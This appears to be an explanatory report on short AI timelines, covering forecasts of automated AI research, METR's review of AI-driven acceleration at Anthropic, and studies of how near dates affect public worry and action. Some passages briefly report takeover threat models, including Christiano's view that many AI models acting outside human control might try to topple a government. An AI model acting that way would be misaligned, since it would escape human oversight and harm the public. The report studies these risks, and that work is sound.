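# How short AI timelines change the social and strategic position of the people who hold them

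## What are short AI timelines, and who holds them now?

An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a given level of ability. The full estimate is a set of probabilities spread over the coming years, but in conversation people tend to give only the median, the year by which they think AI is as likely as not to have reached that level. People with short timelines believe superhuman AI has a large chance of arriving within about five years.

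They most often mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most mental work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Many forecasters who expect AGI soon also expect superintelligence soon after it, because they think an intelligence explosion is possible. If AI systems did the research that improves AI systems, each generation would help build the next one faster, and decades' worth of progress might take months. Researchers also call this recursive self-improvement (RSI). One of the main disagreements between people with short and long timelines is whether progress would speed up this much.

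### Probabilities rather than dates

Suppose Anna gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 and 50% by the end of 2030. Ben's median is 2045, but he still gives 10% by the end of 2029. If they compare only their medians, they are fifteen years apart and Ben sounds relaxed. Yet he thinks there is a 10% chance of an enormous change within about three years, and few people would ignore the same odds of a flood.

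The spread also determines how much someone should learn from a year without AGI. Anna put the odds that 2027 will end without AGI at 80%. If it does, and she has learned nothing else in the meantime, her probability of AGI by the end of 2030 should drop from 50% to 37.5%, because 30 of her remaining 80 percentage points lie in the years 2028 to 2030. Ben has less to revise. If 2029 ends without AGI, his median moves somewhat past 2045 and little else changes.

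### Forecasts of different things

Some of the apparent disagreement over dates arises because forecasters are predicting different events. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, avoids the term "AGI" because experts use it in such different ways that she thinks it confuses more than it clarifies.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, divides AI progress into several milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines one of them, the Automated Coder, as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the next, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's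 best human researchers without AI help. A later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), could automate all white-collar work, including law and medicine, which an Automated Coder could be very bad at.

Other groups forecast different milestones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has predicted that "powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to clarify that forecast and judged it unlikely to come true. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, built a simple model of when AI will do 99% of AI research and development.

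The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the most demanding definition of AGI. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts alongside superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction. The panellists forecast the year in which more than half of them will agree that such a system exists.

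| Milestone | Who, and when they said it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Median of mid-2028 |
| "Powerful AI" | Anthropic, as Redwood Research reports | By early 2027 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| TED-AI | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
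| 99% of AI R&D automated | Kwa of METR, February 2026 | About 2032 |
| AGI on the strict definition | Expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Median of 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| AGI on the strict definition | Superforecasters, same survey | Median of 2047, if it comes before 2100 |

Kokotajlo's forecast date for an AI coder is later than his group's date for a full AI researcher, which is a harder milestone, only because the two forecasts were made seven months apart and a lot of news came out in between.

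The dates 2027 and 2050 could in principle both be right, because a Superhuman AI Researcher kept inside one company would not be on sale and might not do accounting. But anyone who believes in a fast intelligence explosion expects such a system to produce the rest within a year or so, so a gap of more than twenty years makes no sense to them. The dates therefore differ partly because the definitions differ and partly because people disagree about what happens once AI can do AI research.

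Probabilities of disaster are different from timelines, although people often discuss them together. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes two of them. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, gives a probability of maybe 20% that AI will go so badly wrong within a year that ordinary life stops. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. We can't infer a median date for AGI from either number.

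### How "long" came to mean what "short" used to

"Short" and "long" AI timelines now refer to shorter periods than they did before ChatGPT. Toner recalled in 2025 that people with "short" timelines used to be those who saw a real chance of extremely advanced AI within ten or twenty years, while people with "long" timelines saw no evidence that it would come in the next thirty. The short view needed a lot of defending then, and Toner points to a 2016 post with 8,500 words of justification for a chance of just over 10% by 2036. By 2025, someone who expected human-level AI in ten or twenty years was considered to have long timelines.

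The shift matters because the earlier debate was about whether to prepare. Safety research, better security at AI companies and international agreement on which systems are too dangerous to build could all take decades, so people with short timelines wanted to start immediately. People with long timelines thought this was a waste and preferred to work on the bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions that existing systems already caused. By the standards of that debate, someone who now holds a "long" view of ten or twenty years has already accepted the argument for starting to prepare.

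### What METR found inside Anthropic

Many of the forecast revisions of late 2026 trace back to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though the companies give it access and free use of their models.

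Four METR researchers worked on the project from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a summary on a small news site, puts their combined effort at about two and a half full-time staff. The researchers interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees on a wide range of agreed topics. They also reviewed benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute (the processing power used to build a model), headcount, internal surveys, and the company's spending on its own AI agents.

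Their main public measurement compares how fast a benchmark score is rising now with how fast it rose before. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but added that 1.3 times or 3 times would not be surprising.

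The cause of the speed-up matters more than its size to anyone worried about an intelligence explosion. METR guessed that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assists them, and METR judged that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although staff reported "signs of life". METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and said it was not confident.

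The most dramatic figure in circulation, and the weakest, comes from informal Slack polls in which employees with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them around twelve times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

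The doubling is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, as Bot Mutiny notes. METR suggested that the figure may have dropped because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. More automation of research, however, could push the true pace above the estimate. Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model had given 1.7 times, and Infobae attributes METR's higher figure to newer models that the public cannot yet use.

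Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. In return, METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing parts, which they did. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said he shared many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might show other developers how to go faster. This is a coherent reason for secrecy, but readers still have to take METR's judgement on trust.

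Mother Jones quotes one sceptic of the intelligence explosion who says the report "is missing too much", and describes critics who doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. One co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it; METR says its updated rules would now require that person to step aside. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, counts against the suspicion that METR has lost its independence from Anthropic. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also said that Anthropic's public report in August had understated the acceleration.

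OpenAI's later research on its own development work casts more doubt on the doubling. It used richer data than METR could publish and, on a similar metric, found only a small increase in the pace of progress. OpenAI's staff did find AI assistance valuable, and Mother Jones reports that many of them use tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI resources a day. Anthropic may have pulled ahead, or the index may reflect something peculiar to Anthropic's models. Either way, METR has evidence of a speed-up of uncertain size at one company, on tasks that are easy to score, but not evidence that the whole industry now moves twice as fast.

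### The forecasts that followed

The AI Futures Project responded within five days. Eli Lifland and colleagues converted METR's estimates into an AI-driven pace of about 1.7 times normal, close to the result of attributing four fifths of the extra 0.9 to AI. That pace apparently arrived five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. Lifland's median had been around 2030, and Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance before 2029. They published in a hurry and said that the modelling might contain errors, but thought it very unlikely that any error would overturn the main result.

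People who hold short timelines often change their dates. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the date earlier.

Paul Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human feedback, and led safety work at the US government's main AI agency until 2026. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces three public lectures he gave in November, in which he argued that AI capabilities will probably improve much faster within the next year or two. He also thinks that as early as 2027, large numbers of AI models acting together outside human control might try to topple a government, and might succeed. His best-known estimate, a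 roughly 50% chance of AI takeover, applies if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes they will do better, and he was speaking only for himself.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The word "naively" marks this as an extrapolation rather than a settled forecast. She also said that the debate most urgently needs far more and better concrete evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes her view that Anthropic appears to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

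These are not all separate confirmations. AI Futures names the METR report as the biggest influence on its revision, Cotra is a colleague of the people who wrote that report, and she and Christiano are married. People in this small circle also disagree. Mowshowitz puts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in that year as the baseline when it is only a possibility. According to Mother Jones, the more common view among AI safety researchers is still that the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

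Some newer material comes from a weak source, therandomarchivist's personal newsletter *2027*. It reports that OpenAI classified a new model as "High" in its capacity for AI self-improvement on 17 November, and quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was starting to get onto the "RSI treadmill". If accurate, these reports suggest that Anthropic is not the only company using AI to build AI, but they don't measure how much this speeds up the work.

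### Experts who expect decades, and sceptics who reject the question

The survey medians of 2050 and 2047 seem to contradict all this, but the 2050 figure is conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, a majority of the panel will agree AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the overall chance passes one half sometime after 2050. Combining a panel's medians like this is rough, but it clearly shows that these experts are more cautious than the headline suggests. They also give about a one in five chance of a very strict form of AGI within thirteen years, which would have counted as a short timeline in the quarrel Toner described.

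The survey is a weaker guide to opinion at the end of 2026 for two reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute collected the answers between 20 April and 11 May, months before the METR report. AI also nearly reached one of the panel's end-of-year forecasts before the survey closed. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The 2050 forecast could still be right, because software tasks are far from covering every non-physical occupation, but the same people might answer differently today.

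Other critics take AI's abilities seriously but doubt that they will lead to an intelligence explosion. They point out that recent gains have come with huge investments of money and computing power, which may not continue. Benchmarks are mostly simulated tests, and the gains are harder to find in data on real-world use. A system that is good at AI research might still not set off runaway progress. These critics can expect AI to transform many industries and overtake people in many fields, and still find talk of losing control in 2027 far-fetched.

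Paris Marx, a left-wing critic of the technology industry, rejects the premises rather than offering a later date. Wennerberg reports that Marx has called the apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that hypes AI companies' products and draws attention away from more ordinary harms. Survey medians leave out this kind of scepticism, since a person who thinks the question is advertising has no date to report. But the claim about hype fits the November evidence badly, because Anthropic hid most of the strongest evidence that its research was speeding up, and METR complained that the company's August report made the acceleration look too small.

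The date a person believes changes their position, even though none of this shows which date is right. Someone who expects superhuman AI in 2050 can discuss it mainly with colleagues, and may well have retired before anyone can say whether they were right. Someone who expects it in 2028 is making a claim about the near future of voters, current officials and their own relatives, so their audience is wider and knows less of the background. Their incentives change too, because they could win or lose a job, a reputation or a policy now. Within a few years, people who remember the claim will see whether it was right. Any work that needs a decade to produce results also starts to look worthwhile only if their forecast is wrong.

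## Does a near date make the public more worried or more willing to act?

When two political scientists gave Americans different dates for the arrival of job-destroying AI, the nearer dates did not worry them more. This result doesn't support the hope, common among people who expect superhuman AI within a few years, that a near date will help them persuade others because listeners will see the danger as a threat to themselves and their children. Polls from late 2026 find widespread fear of AI, even of extinction, but the published questions don't show how soon people expect the harm.

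### The argument from the listener's own lifetime

Anyone who expects AGI in 2090 and wants people to prepare now has to make them care about a world that most of them won't live to see. The usual philosophical argument for caring is longtermism, the view that improving the far future is one of the most important moral tasks of our time because so many people could live in it. That is a lot to ask a stranger to accept, and short timelines make it unnecessary. People who accept that AGI might come by 2030 and might be deadly have a reason to prepare simply because they want to stay alive.

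In *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist* (2024), AI safety researcher Seth Herd says that arguments about AI risk should focus on the near term, because he thinks people barely care about possibilities even twenty years out. A commenter pointed to an earlier forum essay that compared longtermism with existential risk as ways of introducing the subject. Herd agreed that it made the same argument, and added that the argument had become more urgent because many people's timelines had since shortened dramatically.

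In Herd's experience, sceptics start by saying that AGI wouldn't kill anyone, but later in the conversation it turns out that they don't expect real AGI in their lifetimes. He sees little point in explaining why AGI might be dangerous until they change their minds about that. He suggests telling them that many of the people with the most relevant expertise expect AGI soon, though more of them expect it later, so it might very well come soon. He warns against asking sceptics what makes them experts, since people who feel insulted cling to their positions.

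A contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *My main predictions on how the AI debate will go* thinks this applies mainly to expert doubters. Ordinary people are often alarmed as soon as they hear that companies are building machines smarter than us, because they know AI from fiction, where it has goals of its own. Clear evidence that such AI exists would make them feel more urgency without changing what they believe. These are impressions from conversations and public statements, and they could easily be wrong about people who never join such conversations.

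Some experimental evidence supports the premise that people care less about lives further in the future. *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports six preregistered studies in which 5,095 American participants weighed saving fewer lives today against a less certain chance of saving more lives in a later generation. Participants valued future lives less as the generation became more distant and as the chance of helping became less certain.

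A near date brings the harm closer, but it may also make the harm seem less likely or make people doubt that anything can be done in time. Commenters on Herd's post raised a version of this objection, distinguishing between caring less about the future and doubting that today's choices will affect it. One thought that people ignore what happens in twenty years mostly because they can't see how their options change it. Herd agreed that people would care more if their decisions clearly mattered, but he said this was hard to apply to AGI because serious thinkers disagree about whether to slow AI down or speed up defensive technology. A date of 2029 doesn't settle that disagreement, and it leaves ordinary voters less time to have an effect.

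### An experiment with three dates

Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested the effect of a nearer date in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (*The Journal of Politics*, 2025). In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 US adults, whom they randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups read that "transformative AI" would arrive and threaten jobs in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth, a control group, received no timeline.

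The texts described experts who predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a summary from Menon's university, gives software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses as examples. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for policies such as a universal basic income, limits on automation, and public money for retraining.

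Shorter timelines generally produced no detectable increase in concern about job loss or in support for any of those three policies. Menon and Zhang also combined the three groups that had read a forecast and compared them with the control group. The forecast readers were somewhat more concerned about technological unemployment, but their policy preferences were no different.

When each date was analyzed separately, only 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss. This doesn't establish that distant dates frighten people more than near ones, because an effect can be significant in one group and fall just short in another without the two groups differing much. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 610 people, which is enough to detect a moderate effect but could miss a small one. It is safer to conclude that the 34-year gap between the earliest and latest dates made surprisingly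 little difference.

The experiment also tested the fear of losing a job, which is milder than what worries most people with short timelines. People recover from losing a job, and many think they would be fine. A claim that AI may kill everyone could have a stronger effect because the stakes are higher, or a weaker one because it is harder to believe. Participants also answered in March 2024, before the models and public warnings of the next two and a half years, so a near date may sound more plausible now than it did then. And they read one short text in a survey, which is a weak substitute for hearing the same thing from a worried friend.

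### How a distant date could worry people more

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which holds that people think abstractly about psychologically distant events, meaning those that feel far away in time, place or likelihood, and in concrete detail about close ones. If only nearness in time mattered, the 2026 group should have been the most worried. The researchers suggested that the 2060 forecast may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption, but they did not test whether participants believed what they read.

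An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose people give a harm today a weight of 1, and the same harm some years away a weight of 1/(1 + 0.1 × years). A harm 3 years away then weighs 1/1.3, or 0.77, and a harm 30 years away weighs 1/4, or 0.25. A listener who believed both warnings equally would worry roughly three times as much about the nearer harm.

Suppose she gives the near warning a 10% chance of being right and the distant one 50%. Multiplying weight by belief gives 0.077 for the near warning and 0.125 for the distant one, so the distant one worries her more. The near warning would worry her more only if she gave it more than about a 16% chance. With these weights, moving the date from 30 years away to 3 increases her worry only if it reduces her belief in the warning by less than about two thirds.

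This listener treats the two warnings as alternatives, but she could give some weight to both. She could think there is a 10% chance that the harm comes in about 3 years and a further 40% chance that it comes in about 30. Her total is then 0.1 × 0.77 plus 0.4 × 0.25, or about 0.18, which is more than the distant warning alone produced. In this model, the near date backfires when someone who rejects it also rejects the rest of the warning. Someone who thinks in probabilities, as forecasters do, would keep the rest. We don't know how many people would do so, and the answer affects whether a speaker should state a year at all.

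Research on climate change suggests that time may not be the most important kind of distance. *How Psychological Distance shapes Americans’ Climate Change Preferences* (2025), a working paper, notes that earlier studies of distance and climate attitudes had mixed results and mostly failed to test each kind separately. In its experiment, 700 Republicans saw descriptions of disasters that varied independently in time, place, likelihood and social closeness, meaning how similar or connected the victims were to the respondent. Social closeness was especially important in that setting. If this carries over to AI, a warning about the listener's own children may work because the listener is close to them, whether or not it mentions a near date such as 2029.

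### Extinction against jobs and children

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared warnings about extinction with warnings about more familiar harms. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction.

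Respondents answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times, alongside different messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, so they can't rate everything as very important.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average. The three messages about children also did well, with roughly equal scores. Existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups but fourth among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract's description of it as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" is slightly exaggerated.

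Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing them. They find it hard to engage with dangers that have no connection to their own experience. They also underestimate exponential growth, so the intelligence explosion in a scenario like *AI 2027* feels unrealistic. The last explanation would make short timelines a handicap, since the speaker has to explain both the danger and why it could come so quickly. But the experiment only ranked messages and did not test any of these explanations.

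The fear of nuclear war is an obvious counterexample, since it moved many people to act. The paper mentions *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on America that affected opinion and policy. It responds that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many millions of people had lived through the Second World War. This is a reasonable answer, but it implies that people can engage with the possibility of mass death once they have something real to compare it to, which serious AI incidents might provide.

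The ranking can show that people preferred the jobs messages, but not that the existential risk messages failed to move anyone, because a ranking always puts something last. It also included only three existential risk messages, a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction. The researchers did not test the effect of different dates, and they describe the existential theme as one of "diffuse or long-term threats", a description that someone with short timelines would try to avoid. They work for campaigning and policy organisations and argue for a strategy based on everyday harms, so an independent replication would be valuable.

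People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but they rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. This fits Menon and Zhang's result, in which people became more worried about unemployment but wanted no new policy.

Other research suggests that talk of extinction does affect people when they don't have to choose between it and another concern. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which stories about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. That counts against the common complaint that such warnings distract the public from the harm AI already does, though the review points out that they might still distract regulators and funders.

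A longer conversation may change people's views more than a short text does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an evening at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. Organisers gave attendees the same survey before and after the event. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development leads to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of the self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

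The attendees had chosen to come, and their estimates were already high compared with those in surveys of experts and the public. There was no comparison group, and they answered the second survey straight after the event, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority started at 93%, which left little room to rise, and ended at 96%. Still, the event gives some reason to think that newcomers will take extinction seriously if someone explains the argument and answers their questions, which a survey vignette can't do.

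### Saying yes to a petition and signing it

The studies so far measured only what people said. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) also measured what they did. Its preregistered experiment, run in late 2024, included 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants read a fictitious political statement about automation and AI that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, or they read nothing. Later they could choose a petition to support and follow a link to sign it on Change.org.

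The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised policies to protect workers. It raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the balanced statement raised it by 4. In the group that read nothing, 64% already wanted intervention. So a political message about AI can change policy views, although Menon and Zhang's forecasts did not. This may be because a politician's statement includes a proposed remedy, while a forecast leaves the listener to think of one.

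None of this made people more willing to act. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement lowered willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points, and the paper concludes that politicising AI reduces mobilisation overall. Almost 43% of participants said they intended to sign, but only around 3% of all participants did.

Because of that gap, polls in which large majorities favour strict rules on AI may not show how many people would act. The public may still act, since even 3% of a country is a lot of people. Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same rate would produce 6.8 million signatures in the United States, but real campaigns can't put a link in front of every adult at the end of a survey. The study is a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed. Its statements concerned jobs and gave no dates, so it can't show whether urgency would narrow the gap.

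### The public's own timelines

A near date may not surprise many Americans, who seem to have expected advanced AI very soon even before most forecasters did. In 2023, the Sentience Institute, which studies how people view AI and other non-human minds, asked a nationally representative sample when different kinds of AI would exist. The median answer was two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. At the end of that year, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus expected AGI in 2032. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which describes an earlier part of the same survey project, also reports that between 2021 and 2023 people came to expect sentient AI sooner and to see AI as more of a threat.

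The pollsters did not define any of the terms, and respondents probably weren't picturing what a forecaster means by AGI. They expected AGI to arrive three years before human-level AI, although many researchers use the two terms for much the same thing. Some may have thought ChatGPT already nearly qualified as AGI.

A Swedish survey described the ability instead and got a very different answer. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, collected 1,026 responses between June and October 2024. Only 28.4% of respondents thought AI would ever lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, and those who did typically expected it to take more than twenty years. 82.6% expected major medical breakthroughs, usually within six to ten years.

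Among Swedish respondents, 33.9% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, a larger share than expected machines that could do every job. These answers may be consistent, since "all types of jobs" includes plumbing and nursing, and a machine might escape control without being able to do either. Or respondents may never have thought about how the two questions fit together. About one in four people invited took part, so the sample may lean towards people interested in the subject.

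Taken at face value, the American figures weaken the argument from the listener's lifetime. The Sentience Institute reasoned that if people expect such AI within five years, policymakers should expect more public support for AI laws soon. Support was high, with 69% in favour of a six-month pause. But two years later, when Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States, respondents still ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment in importance. A person can say that superintelligence is five years away and still worry more about other problems. Either the short date doesn't create urgency, or people who give it in a survey don't believe it the way someone who changes career over it does.

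### Opinion in the autumn of 2026

By late 2026, American pollsters were asking directly about the end of humanity. The research firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the breakdown. Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* summarises an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post.

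| Survey | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | Concerned that AI is likely to cause human extinction? | 48% concerned |
| Politico, September 2026 | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
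| ABC News and Washington Post, October 2026 | Is human extinction a high risk of the growth of AI? | 33% say high |

The share of Americans who take the risk seriously ranges from a third to nearly three quarters, probably mostly because the questions are worded differently. People can be concerned about something they think is unlikely, and a "moderate" risk could mean 5% to one person and 40% to another. The 2023 question also differs too much from the later ones for the results to show a trend. But under any of these wordings, someone who says in 2026 that AI could cause human extinction is raising a possibility that tens of millions of Americans already take seriously.

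A near date may have contributed to this fear, but the polls don't show whether it did. Politico's summary, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, refers to AI destroying humanity "one day", which gives no date. The timing also makes it harder to separate causes. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher had just resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for the leading companies to slow down together. Respondents might have reacted to the forecasts, to the resignation, or to a company asking for restraint on its own product. Of the respondents, 26% thought industry leaders' warnings about extinction were a marketing stunt.

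One comparison suggests that some attitudes were fairly stable. In September, 53% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. That figure would probably have shifted if the warnings of that summer and autumn had transformed opinion, although people could become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about AI's effect on daily life.

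People usually rank extinction below more familiar dangers, as they did in the message test. The Pulse of NH reports that 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, compared with 33% for extinction. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Chapman University's annual survey of fears put AI in the top ten for the first time in 2026, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Respondents ranked harm to the political process third and harm to the economy seventh. Chapman collected those answers in the spring, before the events of the summer.

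Support for strict policies is already so high that a nearer date could not raise it much. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten want AI kept under human control. People are more divided over stronger measures. Politico's poll found 48% in favor of pausing the development of more advanced AI and 31% in favor of continuing, while CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI down rather than stop it. If a near date does influence the public, it is more likely to change support for a pause, or how much AI matters to people when they vote, than support for safety standards.

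If people worry about their own lifetimes, the young should be the most worried about AI, because they have the most years to lose. Polls offer a rough test of this, with conflicting results. In a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 or over. But in the ABC News and Washington Post poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 or over.

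The two results can both be right because the questions are different. Young people could find AI exciting and still think it is bad for society. Older people may also be worrying about their children's and grandchildren's lifetimes, since Trippenbach and colleagues found that people over 65 with adult children responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs. Both 2029 and 2045 fall within the expected lifetime of a ten-year-old grandchild, so the nearer date may matter less to a grandparent than the argument assumes.

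The clearest sign of people acting on their views of AI in 2026 has been local opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Marketplace reports that bipartisan opposition in communities hardened after the spring. About two thirds of Americans oppose new data centres, and a larger share opposes them in their own area. Many of their stated reasons are about water and electricity prices, which require no forecast about superintelligence. Data centres are also close in both place and time, and residents can object to a particular building.

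Some of the opposition to data centres does seem to be about AI itself. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative included safety standards, protections against extreme risks and help for workers, support for the ban fell to 38%. The institute surveyed an opt-in online panel, and its package mixed job retraining with protection from catastrophe, so we can't tell which part changed people's minds. The result still matters to someone with short timelines, because these voters care enough about AI to have a view on a local data centre, and a fifth of them changed their answer when the alternative included AI rules.

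## What does it cost a person to say that superhuman AI may be a few years away?

People who say that superhuman AI may be a few years away risk looking foolish. They also imply, even if they don't mean to, that their listeners' plans may come to nothing. Someone who predicts the same AI for 2070 runs little risk of doing either, because that date is too distant to affect their listeners' plans for a degree, a wedding or a mortgage.

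A college student writes in *Reflections on AI Timelines* (2026) that many of their friends want to become lawyers, which means another five or six years of college and law school. Under Daniel Kokotajlo's April 2026 forecast, superintelligence is more likely than not to exist by then. The student feels that every remark about the future needs the caveat that it holds only if AI stops improving, and finds this alienating and a bit sad.

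The friends could fairly object that the student overstates the case. The post tells them "No, you won't finish law school and become a lawyer", but a median of 2030 leaves an even chance that superintelligence comes later, and most forecasters expect it later than Kokotajlo does. It would be more accurate to say that a law degree may turn out to be worth much less than usual. That is still unwelcome news that strains the friendship, and the listener may never benefit from it. It's hard to act on, since dropping out would be a mistake if the forecast is wrong.

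### Why nobody reports the smoke

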